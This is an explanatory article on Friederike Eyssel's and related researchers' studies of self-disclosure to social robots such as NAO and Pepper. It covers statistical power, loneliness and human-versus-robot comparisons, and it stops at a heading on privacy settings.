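# Friederike Eyssel on self-disclosure to robots and privacy

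## What self-disclosure is and why it is studied with robots

Friederike Eyssel is a social psychologist at Bielefeld University in Germany who studies how people perceive and treat robots. Part of her research is on self-disclosure, which means telling someone personal information, thoughts or feelings. Psychologists have long studied self-disclosure between friends, partners and strangers. Eyssel and her colleagues study what happens when the listener is a social robot, a robot built to interact with people through speech, gesture and other social signals. In *The Role of Self-Disclosure in Human-Robot-Interaction*, Eyssel, Wullenkord and Nitsch (2017) tested whether self-disclosure changes how people see a robot. Her group has since studied loneliness, people's motives for confiding in a robot, and the privacy of what they tell it.

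### Eyssel's path to robots

Eyssel came to robots from the study of prejudice. In her Bielefeld University profile, *Prof.'in Dr. Friederike A. Eyssel*, she recalls a scholarship with a graduate school on "group-focused enmity", which roughly means hostility towards people because of the group they belong to. That work drew her to dehumanization, and to why people deny essentially human traits to other humans. At the same time, she began to study the reverse, why people attribute humanlike traits to things that are not human. She continued this research as an assistant professor at CITEC, Bielefeld's centre for cognitive interaction technology, and since 2015 she has held a tenured professorship in Applied Social Psychology and Gender Research at the university.

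Her lab still studies sexism and the blaming of victims of sexual aggression alongside attitudes to robots and smart homes. According to its page, *Applied Social Psychology and Gender Research* (Bielefeld University), the lab applies well-established concepts from social psychology to human-robot interaction. Self-disclosure and ambivalence are two such concepts. A person who rates robots midway between "bad" and "good" may be indifferent or may feel strongly in both directions, and Stapels and Eyssel (2021) argued in *Let's not be indifferent about robots* that neutral ratings hide ambivalence. For example, an ambivalent person may want a robot's company but dislike having a camera in the living room. Augustine's Bielefeld dissertation, *Self-Disclosure in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), brought together the group's papers on loneliness during the COVID-19 pandemic and on the motives and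 risks of confiding in robots and in humans.

Social psychologists study self-disclosure to robots for both practical and scientific reasons. Engineers are designing robots as companions for private homes, and a companion is of little use if it knows nothing about its owner. Robots also give researchers more control over experiments. A human listener judges, remembers, sympathises and gossips, and an experimenter cannot easily prevent any of this. A robot can repeat the same script in the same tone to every participant, and the researcher can change one feature of it at a time.

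### Depth, breadth and liking

Psychologists describe self-disclosure by its depth, which is how intimate the shared information is, and its breadth, which is how much a person shares. A man who tells a friend that he fears his marriage is ending discloses more deeply than if he had told the friend what he ate for lunch. A new colleague who mentions her home town, brothers, bad knee and holiday plans in one coffee break discloses broadly but not deeply.

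Both terms are central to social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor developed in 1973. They proposed that relationships grow as people disclose more, and more intimately, and compared a person to an onion whose outer layers come off first. EBSCO's *Social penetration theory* lists four stages: an orientation stage of superficial talk, an exploratory stage when people begin to share feelings, an affective stage when they discuss private matters, and a stable stage of deep intimacy. Critics object that real relationships can skip stages or go back to earlier ones. The theory is still a useful caution about robot experiments, because a participant who meets a robot once in a laboratory is at the orientation stage, when Altman and Taylor would not expect much intimacy even with a human partner.

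The meta-analysis *Self-disclosure and liking* (1994) found three distinct effects among humans. People who disclose intimate things tend to be liked more than people who disclose less, people disclose more to those they already like, and people come to like someone more as a result of having disclosed to that person. These findings suggest that people might like a robot more if it talks about "itself", or if it gets them to talk about themselves. But because liking also leads to disclosure, a correlation between the two doesn't show which came first. To find out, a researcher has to assign participants at random to a personal or an impersonal conversation.

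Disclosure alone is probably not enough to create intimacy. In a model that the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed in 1988, the speaker also has to feel understood, validated and cared for by the partner. Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco (1998), in *Intimacy as an interpersonal process*, tested the model with diaries. For one or two weeks, participants recorded right after each social interaction what they and their partner had disclosed, how responsive the partner had seemed and how intimate the exchange had felt. A robot can easily ask a personal question, but it is much less clear whether it can make anyone feel understood, and a scripted reply that misses the point might be worse than no reply.

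### What people hope to gain and what they fear

People do not tell everything to everyone. Omarzu (2000), in *A Disclosure Decision Model*, set out how they choose. She started from five rewards that a person may seek by disclosing:

- social approval, as when someone mentions a promotion to a new acquaintance;
- intimacy, or getting closer to the listener;
- relief of distress, or getting something off one's chest;
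- social control, which means influencing what others do, as when an employee mentions a sick child in the hope of a lighter week;
- identity clarification, or finding out who one is by putting it into words.

Carbone and Loewenstein summarise the stages of this decision in *The drive to disclose*. First, something in the situation brings one of the goals to mind. The person then considers whether disclosure would serve that goal and whether a suitable listener is available. The person weighs how useful and how risky disclosure would be only after deciding to disclose, and this affects how much they say and how intimate it is.

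Omarzu predicted that at this last stage, people will talk longer and about fewer topics when disclosure seems more useful, and less intimately when it seems riskier. For example, a woman who badly needs to talk about her divorce will talk about it for an hour and about little else. If she suspects that her listener gossips, she may still talk for an hour but keep to practical matters such as lawyers and furniture. This implies that anything that makes a robot seem like a risky confidant should reduce the depth of disclosure in particular.

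The risks in the model are rejection, where the listener thinks less of the speaker or withdraws; betrayal, where the listener passes the information on; and discomfort for the listener. Carbone and Loewenstein add material harms, most of them created by the internet: a lost job, a burglary, identity theft, or personal data that a company keeps indefinitely and uses to set prices or choose whom to hire.

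People should fear rejection less when they talk to a robot. *Opening Up to Social Robots* starts from the idea that robots don't judge, so they may help people past the social and emotional barriers that keep them silent with other people. Worry about making the listener uncomfortable should also nearly disappear. Betrayal is still possible, however. A robot has no friends to tell, but it may have a camera, a microphone, a memory and an internet connection, so the manufacturer, a hacker or a state agency could get hold of a conversation that the speaker thought was private. Perceived privacy risk is a person's own estimate of the danger that someone will misuse their personal information or pass it on. With a human friend it depends mostly on the friend's character, whereas with a robot it depends on where the data go, which most owners cannot see.

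The rewards of self-disclosure also change when the listener is a robot. Relief of distress seems the most likely to remain, because a person can vent without getting much response. Identity clarification may remain too, since even a diary can provide it. Social approval and intimacy seem doubtful, since approval means little from something that cannot disapprove. There is also little reason to disclose for social control, although a person might tell a household robot about her habits so that it adapts to them.

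Carbone and Loewenstein argue that people often disclose things without the deliberation assumed so far. In their view, the urge to disclose can build up like hunger until talking satisfies it, and regret sometimes follows. They point to confessions, which can damage the relationships that disclosure is supposed to serve. Of 195 people in their research who had confessed something anonymously online, 87% said they had done it at least partly to vent. Carbone and Loewenstein don't reject Omarzu's model of deliberate disclosure, but want to add an impulsive route to it. If they are right, people could tell a robot at home a good deal that, if asked beforehand, they would have said they'd keep to themselves.

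### Seeing a mind in a machine

How far a robot can offer approval or threaten rejection depends on what people take it to be. Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. In *Model of dual anthropomorphism*, Złotowski, Sumioka, Eyssel and colleagues review the three-factor theory of why people anthropomorphize: they know more about humans than about anything else and apply that knowledge to unfamiliar things, they want to explain and understand what those things do, and they want company. The last factor implies that lonely people should see a robot as more human. Eyssel and Reich found this in an earlier experiment, in which participants who had recalled an episode of loneliness or exclusion credited a humanoid robot with more mental capacities than those who had recalled a neutral episode.

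People also differ in how readily they anthropomorphize in general. Psychologists measure this with a questionnaire about machines, animals and nature. Respondents answer questions such as "To what extent does a car have free will?" on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers can treat the score as a covariate, a measured difference between participants that the statistical analysis takes into account.

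Mind attribution is a narrower idea. It is the degree to which a person credits a robot with agency, such as planning and self-control, and with experience, meaning feelings such as fear, pleasure and pain. Someone might agree that a robot can work towards a goal but deny that it can be afraid. Experience seems more important for confiding, since only a listener with feelings can feel hurt or sympathise. The 2017 experiment used NAO, a humanoid robot made by Aldebaran that is about 58 centimetres tall and can speak, walk and gesture with its arms.

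However, questionnaires about robot minds may miss implicit anthropomorphism, which is fast and intuitive. Złotowski and colleagues distinguish it from explicit anthropomorphism, which is a considered judgment. They had 40 students in Japan host a quiz game with a robot, Robovie R2, as the contestant. For some students, the robot responded to feedback on its answers with gestures and cries of joy or dismay; for others, it just acknowledged the feedback. Afterwards, the experimenters told some participants that they would have to explain their questionnaire answers, to make them think harder. The questionnaires measured explicit anthropomorphism. To measure the implicit kind, the experimenters showed participants a picture of a robot for a tenth of a second and then a silhouette, which they had to classify as a human or an object as quickly as they could.

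The robot also asked each participant to rate its performance from 1 to 100. Its performance never varied, so the experimenters took differences in the ratings as a sign of how far participants were treating it as a social being, much as people are polite to someone's face. This social treatment was related to implicit but not explicit anthropomorphism. The result needs some caution because the sample was small, with forty people across four conditions. But it fits an old observation that people behave socially towards computers and then deny seeing anything human in them. Someone could confide in NAO as if it were listening and still answer "not at all" to a questionnaire item about whether it has feelings.

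It is also unclear whether people disclose more to a more humanlike machine. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes two conflicting theories about chatbots. One is that people disclose less to a humanlike chatbot because they fear the same social risks as with a real person. The other is that a human face encourages disclosure by giving people a starting point for a deeper connection. In terms of Omarzu's model, a humanlike appearance may raise both the rewards and the risks of disclosure, and theory alone cannot establish which will have more influence.

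### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Studies of self-disclosure and robots ask different things, even when their titles sound alike.

- **Does disclosure change how people see a robot?** Here the experimenter varies the conversation and measures opinions of the robot, such as how likeable it is or how much of a mind it has.
- **Do people tell a robot as much as they tell a person?** Here the experimenter varies the listener and examines what participants disclose. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025), for example, set disclosures to a human beside disclosures to a robot and to an agent without a body.
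- **What makes people willing to tell a robot more?** Here the listener stays a robot, and the researcher looks at what differs between robots, situations or people: privacy settings, loneliness, mood. In *Opening Up to Social Robots*, the researchers related what 39 participants disclosed to their emotional states and to how comforting they found the robot's replies.

These questions need separate answers. People might tell a robot everything they would tell a friend and like it no better afterwards, or grow fond of a robot that talks about its day and still tell it nothing. Eyssel's 2017 experiment concerns how people see the robot. It had no human listener, so it did not compare robots with human confidants, though readers often think it did.

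Studies also differ in how they measure disclosure. Willingness to disclose is what people say they would tell a robot. In a typical study of willingness, participants see a picture and a short description of the robot, imagine a conversation with it, and rate how ready they would be to talk about various topics. This method is inexpensive and lets researchers ask about robots that are not yet on the market. Actual disclosure is what people tell a robot that is in front of them, which researchers measure by recording and analysing their words. People may disclose less than they said they would, because an imagined robot cannot embarrass them, or far more if they are impulsive talkers. People's later impressions of how much they disclosed are a separate measure, and *Let's talk about it! subjective and objective disclosures to social robots* compares these impressions with what observers can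 find in their words.

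## The 2017 experiment with a NAO robot

Eyssel and colleagues presented their experiment in Lisbon at RO-MAN 2017, an international symposium on human-robot communication. They wanted to know whether personal conversation would improve people's opinion of NAO, as it often improves their opinions of each other.

The experimenters randomly assigned each of 81 participants to one of four conversations. In the first, NAO disclosed personal information about itself. In the second, it asked personal questions, so the participant had to disclose information instead. The other two conversations were controls, in which NAO either stated facts or asked factual questions.

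| | Personal content | Factual content |
|---|---|---|
| **NAO talks, the participant listens** | NAO discloses personal information | NAO states facts |
| **NAO asks, the participant answers** | NAO asks personal questions | NAO asks factual questions |

Comparing the columns and rows shows whether it matters that a conversation is personal and who does the talking, respectively. No condition had a human partner, and the experiment measured participants' opinions of NAO, not how much they told it.

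### Results

Eyssel and her co-authors expected self-disclosure to affect how likeable participants found NAO, how good they thought the interaction was, whether they wanted further contact with the robot, and how much of a mind they attributed to it. Self-disclosure had no significant direct effect on any of these.

When the researchers added participants' general tendency to anthropomorphize as a covariate, however, self-disclosure did significantly affect mind attribution.

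Eyssel and colleagues also suggested, as a possibility for others to test, that the form of a conversation may shape people's impressions more than whether its content is personal. A participant who listens to a robot's monologue is passive, whereas one who answers questions takes an active part.

### What 81 participants can and cannot rule out

A non-significant result may mean there is no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Cohen's d expresses the size of an effect as the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Researchers usually want a study to have at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect they are looking for.

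With about 40 people in each column of the table, the 2017 experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was about d = 0.6 or more. It had about a 60% chance of detecting a medium effect and a 15% chance of detecting a small one. To raise the chance for a small effect to 80%, the researchers would have needed nearly 800 participants. A large effect of personal conversation is therefore unlikely, since the experiment would probably have found it, but a small or medium one is still quite possible.

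Comparisons between two single conditions had even less statistical power. Each condition had about 20 people, so the researchers would have needed a difference of about d = 0.9 to detect it reliably. This matters because the personal column combines two different experiences, hearing a robot talk about itself and talking about oneself. If people enjoyed answering personal questions but found NAO's own disclosures silly, the two effects could cancel out in the column average. To detect this, the researchers would have had to test whether personal content had a different effect in each row. They would have had an 80% chance of finding such a pattern only if the two effects differed by about 1.25 standard deviations, which is very large for a short conversation.

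### An effect that appears only with a covariate

People vary widely in how readily they attribute feelings to machines. This variation spreads out the scores within each condition and can hide a modest difference between conditions, so accounting for it with a covariate makes the analysis more sensitive. A covariate can also correct for chance imbalances from random assignment. With only 20 people in each condition, one group could easily end up with more people who tend to see feelings in machines.

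Extra analyses create extra chances of a false positive. If disclosure had no effect and the four outcomes were independent, testing each at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. Repeating the tests with a covariate adds more chances, and trying several covariates would add still more. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by publishing their planned analysis before they collect the data.

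Controlling for a general tendency to anthropomorphize was sensible in the 2017 experiment, because that tendency should predict how much of a mind someone sees in NAO. But the direct test found no effect, so the adjusted result is better treated as a hypothesis for a new experiment than as an established effect.

The result also does not show that disclosure only works on people who anthropomorphize readily. Researchers would need a different test and more participants to find out whether disclosure has a larger effect on those people than on others. An effect on mind attribution could also be either an increase or a decrease. A robot that talks about its feelings might seem to have more of a mind, or people might find the talk so hard to believe that it reminds them that the robot lacks one.

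Other findings about how people see robots have failed to replicate. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) reports that a robot's behaviour and the experimenters' description of it influenced mind attribution in two virtual experiments, but not in a third with a real robot. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a study of whether people trust a robot more when they are involved in its actions. The study found a significant effect, which disappeared when the researchers repeated it with a larger sample. The review adds that researchers have little incentive to run replications because publishers favour new and significant results.

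### Other robots that talk about themselves

Most experiments on robots' self-disclosure have found little benefit. The main exception is *Tell Me More*, which came a year before Eyssel's paper. Martelaro, Nneji and colleagues had a small robot teach 61 high school students to build an electronic circuit. The robot made vulnerable remarks to half of the students, such as "Sometimes I get lonely. I don't have many friends," and stated facts about its hardware to the others. Students trusted the vulnerable robot more and felt more companionship with it. The experimenters also varied how expressive the robot was through its face, colours and arm movements. Students reported disclosing more to the robot when it was expressive, but not when it was vulnerable.

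Herzog and Rogner (2022), in *Let Me Introduce Myself*, found no such benefit in a hospital scenario. A care robot introduced itself by listing its tasks, and in one of two versions it also gave some personal information. Trust, acceptance, likeability, anthropomorphism and mind attribution did not differ significantly between the versions, although acceptance and likeability were slightly higher for the robot that disclosed. This setup is close to the top row of Eyssel's table, since the robot was presenting itself to a listener.

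The topic of disclosure may not matter much for trust either. In *Changing human's impression of empathy from agent by verbalizing agent's position*, Tsumura and Yamada (2024) had a robotic agent talk about one of six topics before a joint task: its opinions, hobbies, work, money, personality or body. The topic affected how much empathy people felt for the agent, but not how much they trusted it.

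Emotional disclosure may even make people uneasy. In Ling and Björling's *Sharing Stress With a Robot* (2020), 36 participants talked about stress with a felt-covered robot whose lines a hidden operator selected. The robot told some participants that it had felt overwhelmed by running several programs at once. It told others that people it had talked to felt overwhelmed, and a third group that its system had crashed because of an overheated battery. Perceived safety, or how relaxed or anxious participants felt, averaged 3.33 with the emotional robot, 3.96 with the one that described other people and 4.08 with the technical one.

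That result is weak evidence, however. Each condition had only 12 people, and perceived safety was the only one of six outcomes to differ significantly. A combined test of all six was not significant (p = .101). Afterwards, 44% of participants also chose the wrong description of the kind of disclosure they had heard. Only four of the 12 people who met the emotional robot said it talked about its own emotions, while five thought it had given them technical information. Some called it "bland" or "cold". Four people in the technical group thought the robot with the overheated battery was sharing its feelings.

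Experiments of this kind generally face this difficulty, because researchers can write a line that would be intimate if a person said it, but they cannot make participants hear it as intimate from a robot. In the largest of these experiments, reported in *On sharing and caring* (2022), Van Straten, Peter and colleagues had 293 children aged 7 to 10 talk to NAO for three or four minutes in an Amsterdam science museum. The children read out eight questions, such as how old NAO was and whether it had brothers or sisters. NAO gave half of the children factual answers. To the others it confided its mechanical weaknesses, for example that the researchers would replace it if it began to malfunction. It sometimes added that it didn't usually talk about this, but some children didn't believe it, because they knew that NAO was talking to many other children or because they thought a robot could not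 decide what to tell people.

NAO's disclosures did not change how close the children felt to it or how much they trusted it. They slightly reduced the children's belief that NAO could understand their feelings, from 3.45 to 3.25 on a five-point scale. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that NAO shared too much too soon, and that it seemed less perceptive because it failed to notice a child's discomfort. That may be right, but the effect only just reached significance (p = .044) in a study that ran many tests. The lack of an effect on trust and closeness is more informative here than in the 2017 experiment. With nearly 150 children in each group, this study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.33, roughly half the size of the difference Eyssel's could detect.

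In *From Small Talk to Rapport*, Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that does not look human. Fifty participants sorted pipe fittings beside an industrial robot arm that sorted pipes and made small talk generated by a language model. In the high-disclosure condition, the arm mentioned invented past experiences, including conversations with other people. Participants told this robot less about themselves than they told one that disclosed little, and they rated it lower for teamwork and coordination. The rating results need the same caution as the 2017 covariate result, because a stepwise procedure selected the covariates in the models.

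Interviews suggested why the disclosures might have backfired. One participant expected the arm to tell another worker what they said, and stopped talking to it. But someone in Ling and Björling's study felt more comfortable because other people had already talked to the robot. People may see a robot that retells others' stories as either experienced or indiscreet.

The effect of a robot's disclosure may also depend on what the person has disclosed. In *Does self-disclosing to a robot induce liking for the robot?*, Mou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) varied whether participants told a robot intimate or non-intimate things, and whether the robot disclosed something in return. They confirmed none of the general effects of disclosure on liking that they had predicted from research on humans. However, participants who had said something intimate liked the robot more if it reciprocated, while those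 who had said something non-intimate liked it less if it did. Such opposite effects can cancel out when averaged, and the 2017 experiment was too small to detect this pattern reliably.

### Does active conversation matter more than content?

Later experiments partly support Eyssel's suggestion about active conversation. The best evidence comes from the other half of the Amsterdam experiment, in which NAO asked some of the children four questions in return. These children trusted NAO more, with an average of 4.09 against 3.85 on a five-point scale (d ≈ 0.34), and believed more strongly that it understood their thoughts. An experiment the size of Eyssel's would detect a difference in trust that small only about a third of the time.

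The questions were about things like the child's age and favourite colour, and van Straten and colleagues observed that the children never told NAO anything private. Closeness did not increase, but trust rose without any intimacy, as one would expect if taking part matters more than personal content. One of the four items in the trust measure asked whether NAO could keep a secret, but a child can't judge that from a chat about colours.

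The experiment did not quite compare listening with conversing, though, because all of the children spoke when they read out the eight questions. The difference was whether NAO seemed interested in the child. The conversations in which it did were also longer, and the researchers did not adjust for length because they regarded the extra length as unavoidable when asking questions.

Questions get people to talk. In the robot-arm experiment, people disclosed more when responding to something the robot had said than when speaking unprompted, and this difference was much larger than the one between the two versions of the robot. But Pineda and colleagues did not assign prompts at random, and an answer to a personal question naturally contains more personal information than an unprompted remark about pipes.

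How the robot responds to an answer matters too. In *A Robot That Listens*, Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025) had a robot ask 60 people the same nine questions, ranging from whether they would like to be famous to their most terrible memory. One version only asked the questions. A second also reacted while people spoke, with sounds such as "oh no", and a third added a reply that reflected what the person had said. The median number of utterances rose from 249 with the first version to 625.5 with the third, and people felt that the third listened much better. Yet they felt no closer to it and rated it no higher for trust or empathy. With only 20 people in each group, the study could have missed smaller differences, but the median closeness rating was 2 out of 7 in all three.

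There is also evidence that content matters once people are conversing. Every student in the circuit-building lesson answered five personal questions, whichever version of the robot taught them, and the robot's vulnerable remarks still increased trust. In Mou and colleagues' experiment, a robot's disclosure increased liking when it followed an intimate disclosure by the participant. In Eyssel's experiment, some participants heard NAO talk about itself and others talked about themselves, but nobody did both.

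## Whether people confide in machines as they do in people

After the 2017 experiment, Eyssel's group also compared robots with humans directly in *Motives and Risks of Self-Disclosure to Robots versus Humans*, a paper by Augustine and Eyssel included in Augustine's dissertation. According to a summary by Pineda and colleagues, participants were more likely to share highly intimate or negative things with robots than with humans, possibly because they saw robots as nonjudgmental companions.

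In Omarzu's decision model, people disclose less intimately when disclosure seems riskier. A man who has gambled away his savings has a lot to lose if his listener thinks less of him. If he is only describing his holiday, there is little to judge, so a robot has no obvious advantage over a human. We would therefore expect people to prefer a machine mainly for the subjects they are most ashamed of.

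However, when researchers recorded people talking about ordinary subjects, they found that people said less to a robot than to a human.

### What people said to a robot, a human and a voice assistant

Laban, George and colleagues (2020), in *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech*, describe three experiments at the University of Glasgow. Each participant talked to a NAO robot, a human and a Google Nest Mini voice assistant, in random order. The first experiment had 26 participants, the second had 27 and the third had 61. Each listener asked about a different part of everyday life. In the third experiment, the topics were work and leisure, relationships, and physical and mental health.

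Laban was the human listener. He used the same script as the machines and stayed silent while participants answered, but he nodded and gestured as he normally would. He also operated both machines from outside the room, although participants were told that the machines worked on their own and that nobody would actively listen unless something went wrong.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had disclosed to each listener. The researchers counted the words in the participants' answers and used software to estimate how emotional the answers were and to measure features of the voice such as pitch.

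| Experiment | Measure | NAO | Human | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (26 people) | Perceived disclosure | 3.30 | 3.76 | 2.84 |
| | Words per disclosure | 97 | 132 | 90 |
| 2 (27 people) | Perceived disclosure | 3.87 | 4.12 | 2.97 |
| | Words per disclosure | 46 | 89 | 47 |
| 3 (61 people) | Perceived disclosure | 3.26 | 3.63 | 2.98 |
| | Words per disclosure | 86 | 127 | 85 |

In the first experiment, participants felt that they had told the human more than NAO, but the difference in word count was not significant. Laban's group first reported this result in *Let's talk about it! subjective and objective disclosures to social robots*. The experiment probably missed a real difference. The gap was 35 words, not much less than the significant gaps of 43 and 41 words in the later experiments, and the answers varied so much in length that the first experiment had only about a 30%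 chance of detecting a 41-word gap. Its result is therefore weak evidence that people only imagine they are holding back from robots.

The second experiment had the opposite pattern. Participants said about half as many words to NAO as to the human, but the difference in how much they felt they had disclosed was small and not significant. They also felt they had told NAO much more than the voice assistant, though they had said almost exactly the same amount to both. People's impressions of how much they have disclosed are therefore a poor guide to how much they have said. These impressions may partly reflect how much the listener seemed like someone to talk to. In all three experiments, participants rated NAO as more capable of sensing and feeling than the voice assistant but did not talk to it at greater length.

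The third experiment is the most informative because it was the largest. Participants said about a third fewer words to NAO than to the human (95% confidence interval: 16 to 66 fewer words). They also felt they had disclosed less. They spoke for an average of 40 seconds to NAO and 49 to the human, a smaller difference that was not significant. These averages imply that people spoke more slowly to the robot, at roughly 130 words a minute instead of 155.

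They also spoke to NAO at a higher pitch, by an average of 55 hertz (about four semitones) in the third experiment but only 19 hertz in the second. Laban and colleagues had programmed NAO to nod while it listened in the third experiment, so noise from its joints might have affected the measurement. However, the researchers filtered the recordings and heard no obvious noise in the sample they checked.

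These experiments don't show that people generally confide more in humans. Every participant talked to the same human, Laban, so his manner could account for part of the difference. He was also a stranger who did not reply, whereas most people confide in friends who do. A friend might have drawn out much more. The robot was at a disadvantage too, because 72% of participants in the third experiment, and a higher share in the first two, had never interacted with a robot before.

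### How people can say less and confide as much

The length, intimacy and topic of a disclosure can vary separately. Suppose a student tells a human in 130 words that she is behind with her rent, her job pays badly, the city has become expensive and she hopes to catch up by summer. She then tells a robot in 85 words that she is behind with her rent and is hiding it from her parents. The topic is the same and the first answer is longer, but the second is more intimate.

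People may say more to humans partly out of politeness. They give a human listener background, soften bad news and fill silences, and might not bother for a robot. Laban and colleagues' measures cannot show whether this happened, since neither word counts nor estimates of emotion measure intimacy. A disclosure as short as "My sister died" can be intimate. People said less to NAO than to humans, but the proportion of emotional language did not differ significantly between listeners in any of the three experiments.

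In *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot* (2025) and its conference version, *Self-disclosure themes and semantics*, Chiang and colleagues analysed conversations from three controlled experiments in which people talked to a human, a robot and an agent without a body. The themes did not differ significantly between listeners, and people expressed their disclosures in very similar ways. The disclosures could still have differed in length, since someone can cover the same themes briefly or at length.

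If the listener chooses the subject, however, similar themes are weaker evidence that people confide in robots as they do in people. A person who answers a question about money will mostly talk about money, whoever asks. To find out whether people would bring different troubles to a robot, researchers would have to let them choose what to talk about. Augustine and Eyssel's result suggests that they might choose more intimate or negative subjects.

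The best evidence on intimacy comes from *Digital confessions*, in which Croes and colleagues report an experiment with 286 people. It compared a human with a chatbot, and more empathetic conversation partners with less empathetic ones. Participants reported equally intimate disclosures to the human and the chatbot. If the groups were about equal in size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.33, so a large difference in perceived intimacy is unlikely. But these were participants' own reports, and Laban's second experiment suggests that such reports can miss a big difference in what people say.

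Participants feared judgment less from the chatbot but trusted the human more. Neither fear of judgment nor trust had a direct effect on how intimate the disclosures were, so less fear does not seem to have made up for less trust. Perceived anonymity was the only variable Croes and colleagues examined that did have a direct effect. This makes it less clear that people need a machine to confide in, since a telephone helpline or a priest behind a screen can also offer anonymity. A household robot that knows its owner's name, voice and habits cannot offer much of it.

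### Believing that the listener is human

A human differs from a robot in body, voice and behaviour, and any of these could affect what people disclose. To isolate the effect of believing that the listener is human, Laban and his colleagues had 22 English-speaking adults talk to two chatbots that were identical except that the researchers introduced one as a human and the other as an AI. According to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, participants disclosed more to the supposed human.

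This result suggests that part of the difference in the Glasgow experiments came from participants knowing who was human, rather than from NAO's stiff gestures or synthetic voice. If so, better hardware would not entirely remove that difference. But the sample was only 22 people, and each met both chatbots, so the difference in labels was hard to miss. Participants may have compared the two and behaved as they thought people should towards a human and a machine.

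The result also seems to conflict with *Digital confessions*, in which the human had no advantage. The two experiments differed in size and in other ways, and people may say more to a supposed human without feeling that they have been more intimate. A useful next experiment would have independent raters judge the intimacy of each disclosure without knowing who the listener was. Researchers could then compare length, rated intimacy and perceived intimacy in the same conversations.

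### Loneliness and the wish to talk to a robot

Averages can also hide differences between people. Lonely people seem especially likely to confide in a robot, since they want company and may have nobody else to tell. Loneliness can be chronic, lasting for years through changes in a person's life, or situational, following an event such as a bereavement, a move or a lockdown.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Eyssel and Augustine (then publishing as Penner) studied loneliness and willingness to disclose. They asked 138 people to recall being excluded, being included, or an ordinary day. Participants then imagined talking to the robot NAO and rated how willing they would be to discuss various topics with it. Recalling exclusion had no effect on these ratings.

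However, people who felt lonelier than they had before the pandemic were more willing to talk to NAO about topics of low intimacy. They also attributed more agency to the robot and looked forward more to a conversation with it. The title of Augustine and Eyssel's paper says that loneliness during the pandemic "enhanced" willingness to disclose. That is stronger than the evidence allows, because they assigned the memories at random but could not randomly assign how lonely people felt during the pandemic.

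This correlation has several possible explanations. Sociable people may have suffered most from the lockdowns and may also be happy to chat with anyone, including a robot. People with more free time may have been both lonelier and more curious about NAO. Admitting to loneliness in a questionnaire is also a form of self-disclosure, so more open people might report both more loneliness and more willingness to talk, even if neither affected the other. Participants also had to judge their earlier loneliness from memory, and their current mood could have affected their answers.

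A significant correlation can also be weak. With 138 people, any correlation above about 0.17 is significant at the usual 5% threshold. At 0.17, differences in loneliness would account for only about 3% of the variation in willingness.

The finding is also about small talk. A person who would tell NAO about a favourite film may not want to tell it about a failing marriage. Small talk with a robot may still matter to lonely people, since the lockdowns took away many casual conversations with colleagues, neighbours and shopkeepers. But the finding differs from Augustine and Eyssel's later one, that people were more likely to share highly intimate or negative things with robots than with humans. Both results can be true, because the loneliness experiment compared people with one another, while the later paper compared robot and human listeners.

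The loneliness experiment is harder to reconcile with Eyssel and Reich's earlier one, in which recalling loneliness or exclusion led people to credit a robot with more mental capacities. People may find it easier to see a mind in a robot than to want to talk to it. The pandemic may also have left most participants feeling isolated already, so that a few minutes spent remembering exclusion added little. Or the earlier effect may have been a false positive or depended on details of the task. Eyssel's group could test these explanations by repeating the memory task outside a pandemic and measuring both mind attribution and willingness to disclose.

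Another of the group's experiments also suggests that a short imagination exercise does little to make people disclose more to a robot. In *Off My Chest with My Robot?*, Lacroix, Landwehr and colleagues (2025) had some participants imagine owning a robot and others imagine a walk in nature. Those who imagined owning a robot liked it more, but they did not anthropomorphize it more, trust it more or disclose more to it. Among humans, by contrast, greater liking does lead to more disclosure. However, only one group had thought about a robot beforehand, so familiarity with the idea, rather than a sense of ownership, might explain the greater liking.

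Distress and social anxiety, like loneliness, may affect how much people confide in robots. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, a paper about caregivers by Laban's group, cites evidence that people with negative emotions tend to disclose more to social robots. It also cites two studies in which people in a bad mood benefited more from telling a robot about it than from writing in a journal or on social media. The comparison was with writing, so these studies do not show that a robot is as good as a sympathetic friend.

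In a further study, people were less tense with a social robot than with a human, and the robot seemed particularly helpful to those with high social anxiety. A lonely person may talk to a robot because no human is available, whereas a socially anxious person may prefer the robot even when a human is available. Fear of rejection explains the socially anxious person's choice better than the lonely person's.

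### Ten conversations instead of one

Most of the experiments so far involved a single meeting, real or imagined. Laban's group also had people talk online to Pepper, a humanoid robot, ten times over five weeks. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* reports that participants disclosed more over time and came to see the robot as more social and competent. Their moods improved after they talked to it, they found its responses increasingly comforting, and they reported feeling less lonely.

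What participants said in real conversations is better evidence about confiding than ratings of an imagined one, and they disclosed more after the first meeting. If novelty had been the only attraction, they would probably have said less as it wore off. Social penetration theory also predicts this growth, so a single session with NAO may underestimate what people would tell a robot they had lived with for a month.

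The fall in loneliness is harder to interpret. Eyssel and Augustine asked whether lonely people are more willing to talk to a robot, but this result concerns whether talking to a robot makes people less lonely. Loneliness can change over five weeks for many reasons, and regular appointments might help even if the robot's replies do not. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the participants with people who spent the same five weeks without a robot or had regular appointments of another kind.

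Laban told PsyPost that in his earlier work people tended to disclose more to a human than to an artificial partner "when they interact with them for the first time". People told Pepper more over ten sessions, but this does not show that robots catch up with humans, because people would probably open up to a human over ten sessions too. If they did so faster than they did with Pepper, the gap would widen.

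## How privacy settings affect what people would tell a home robot

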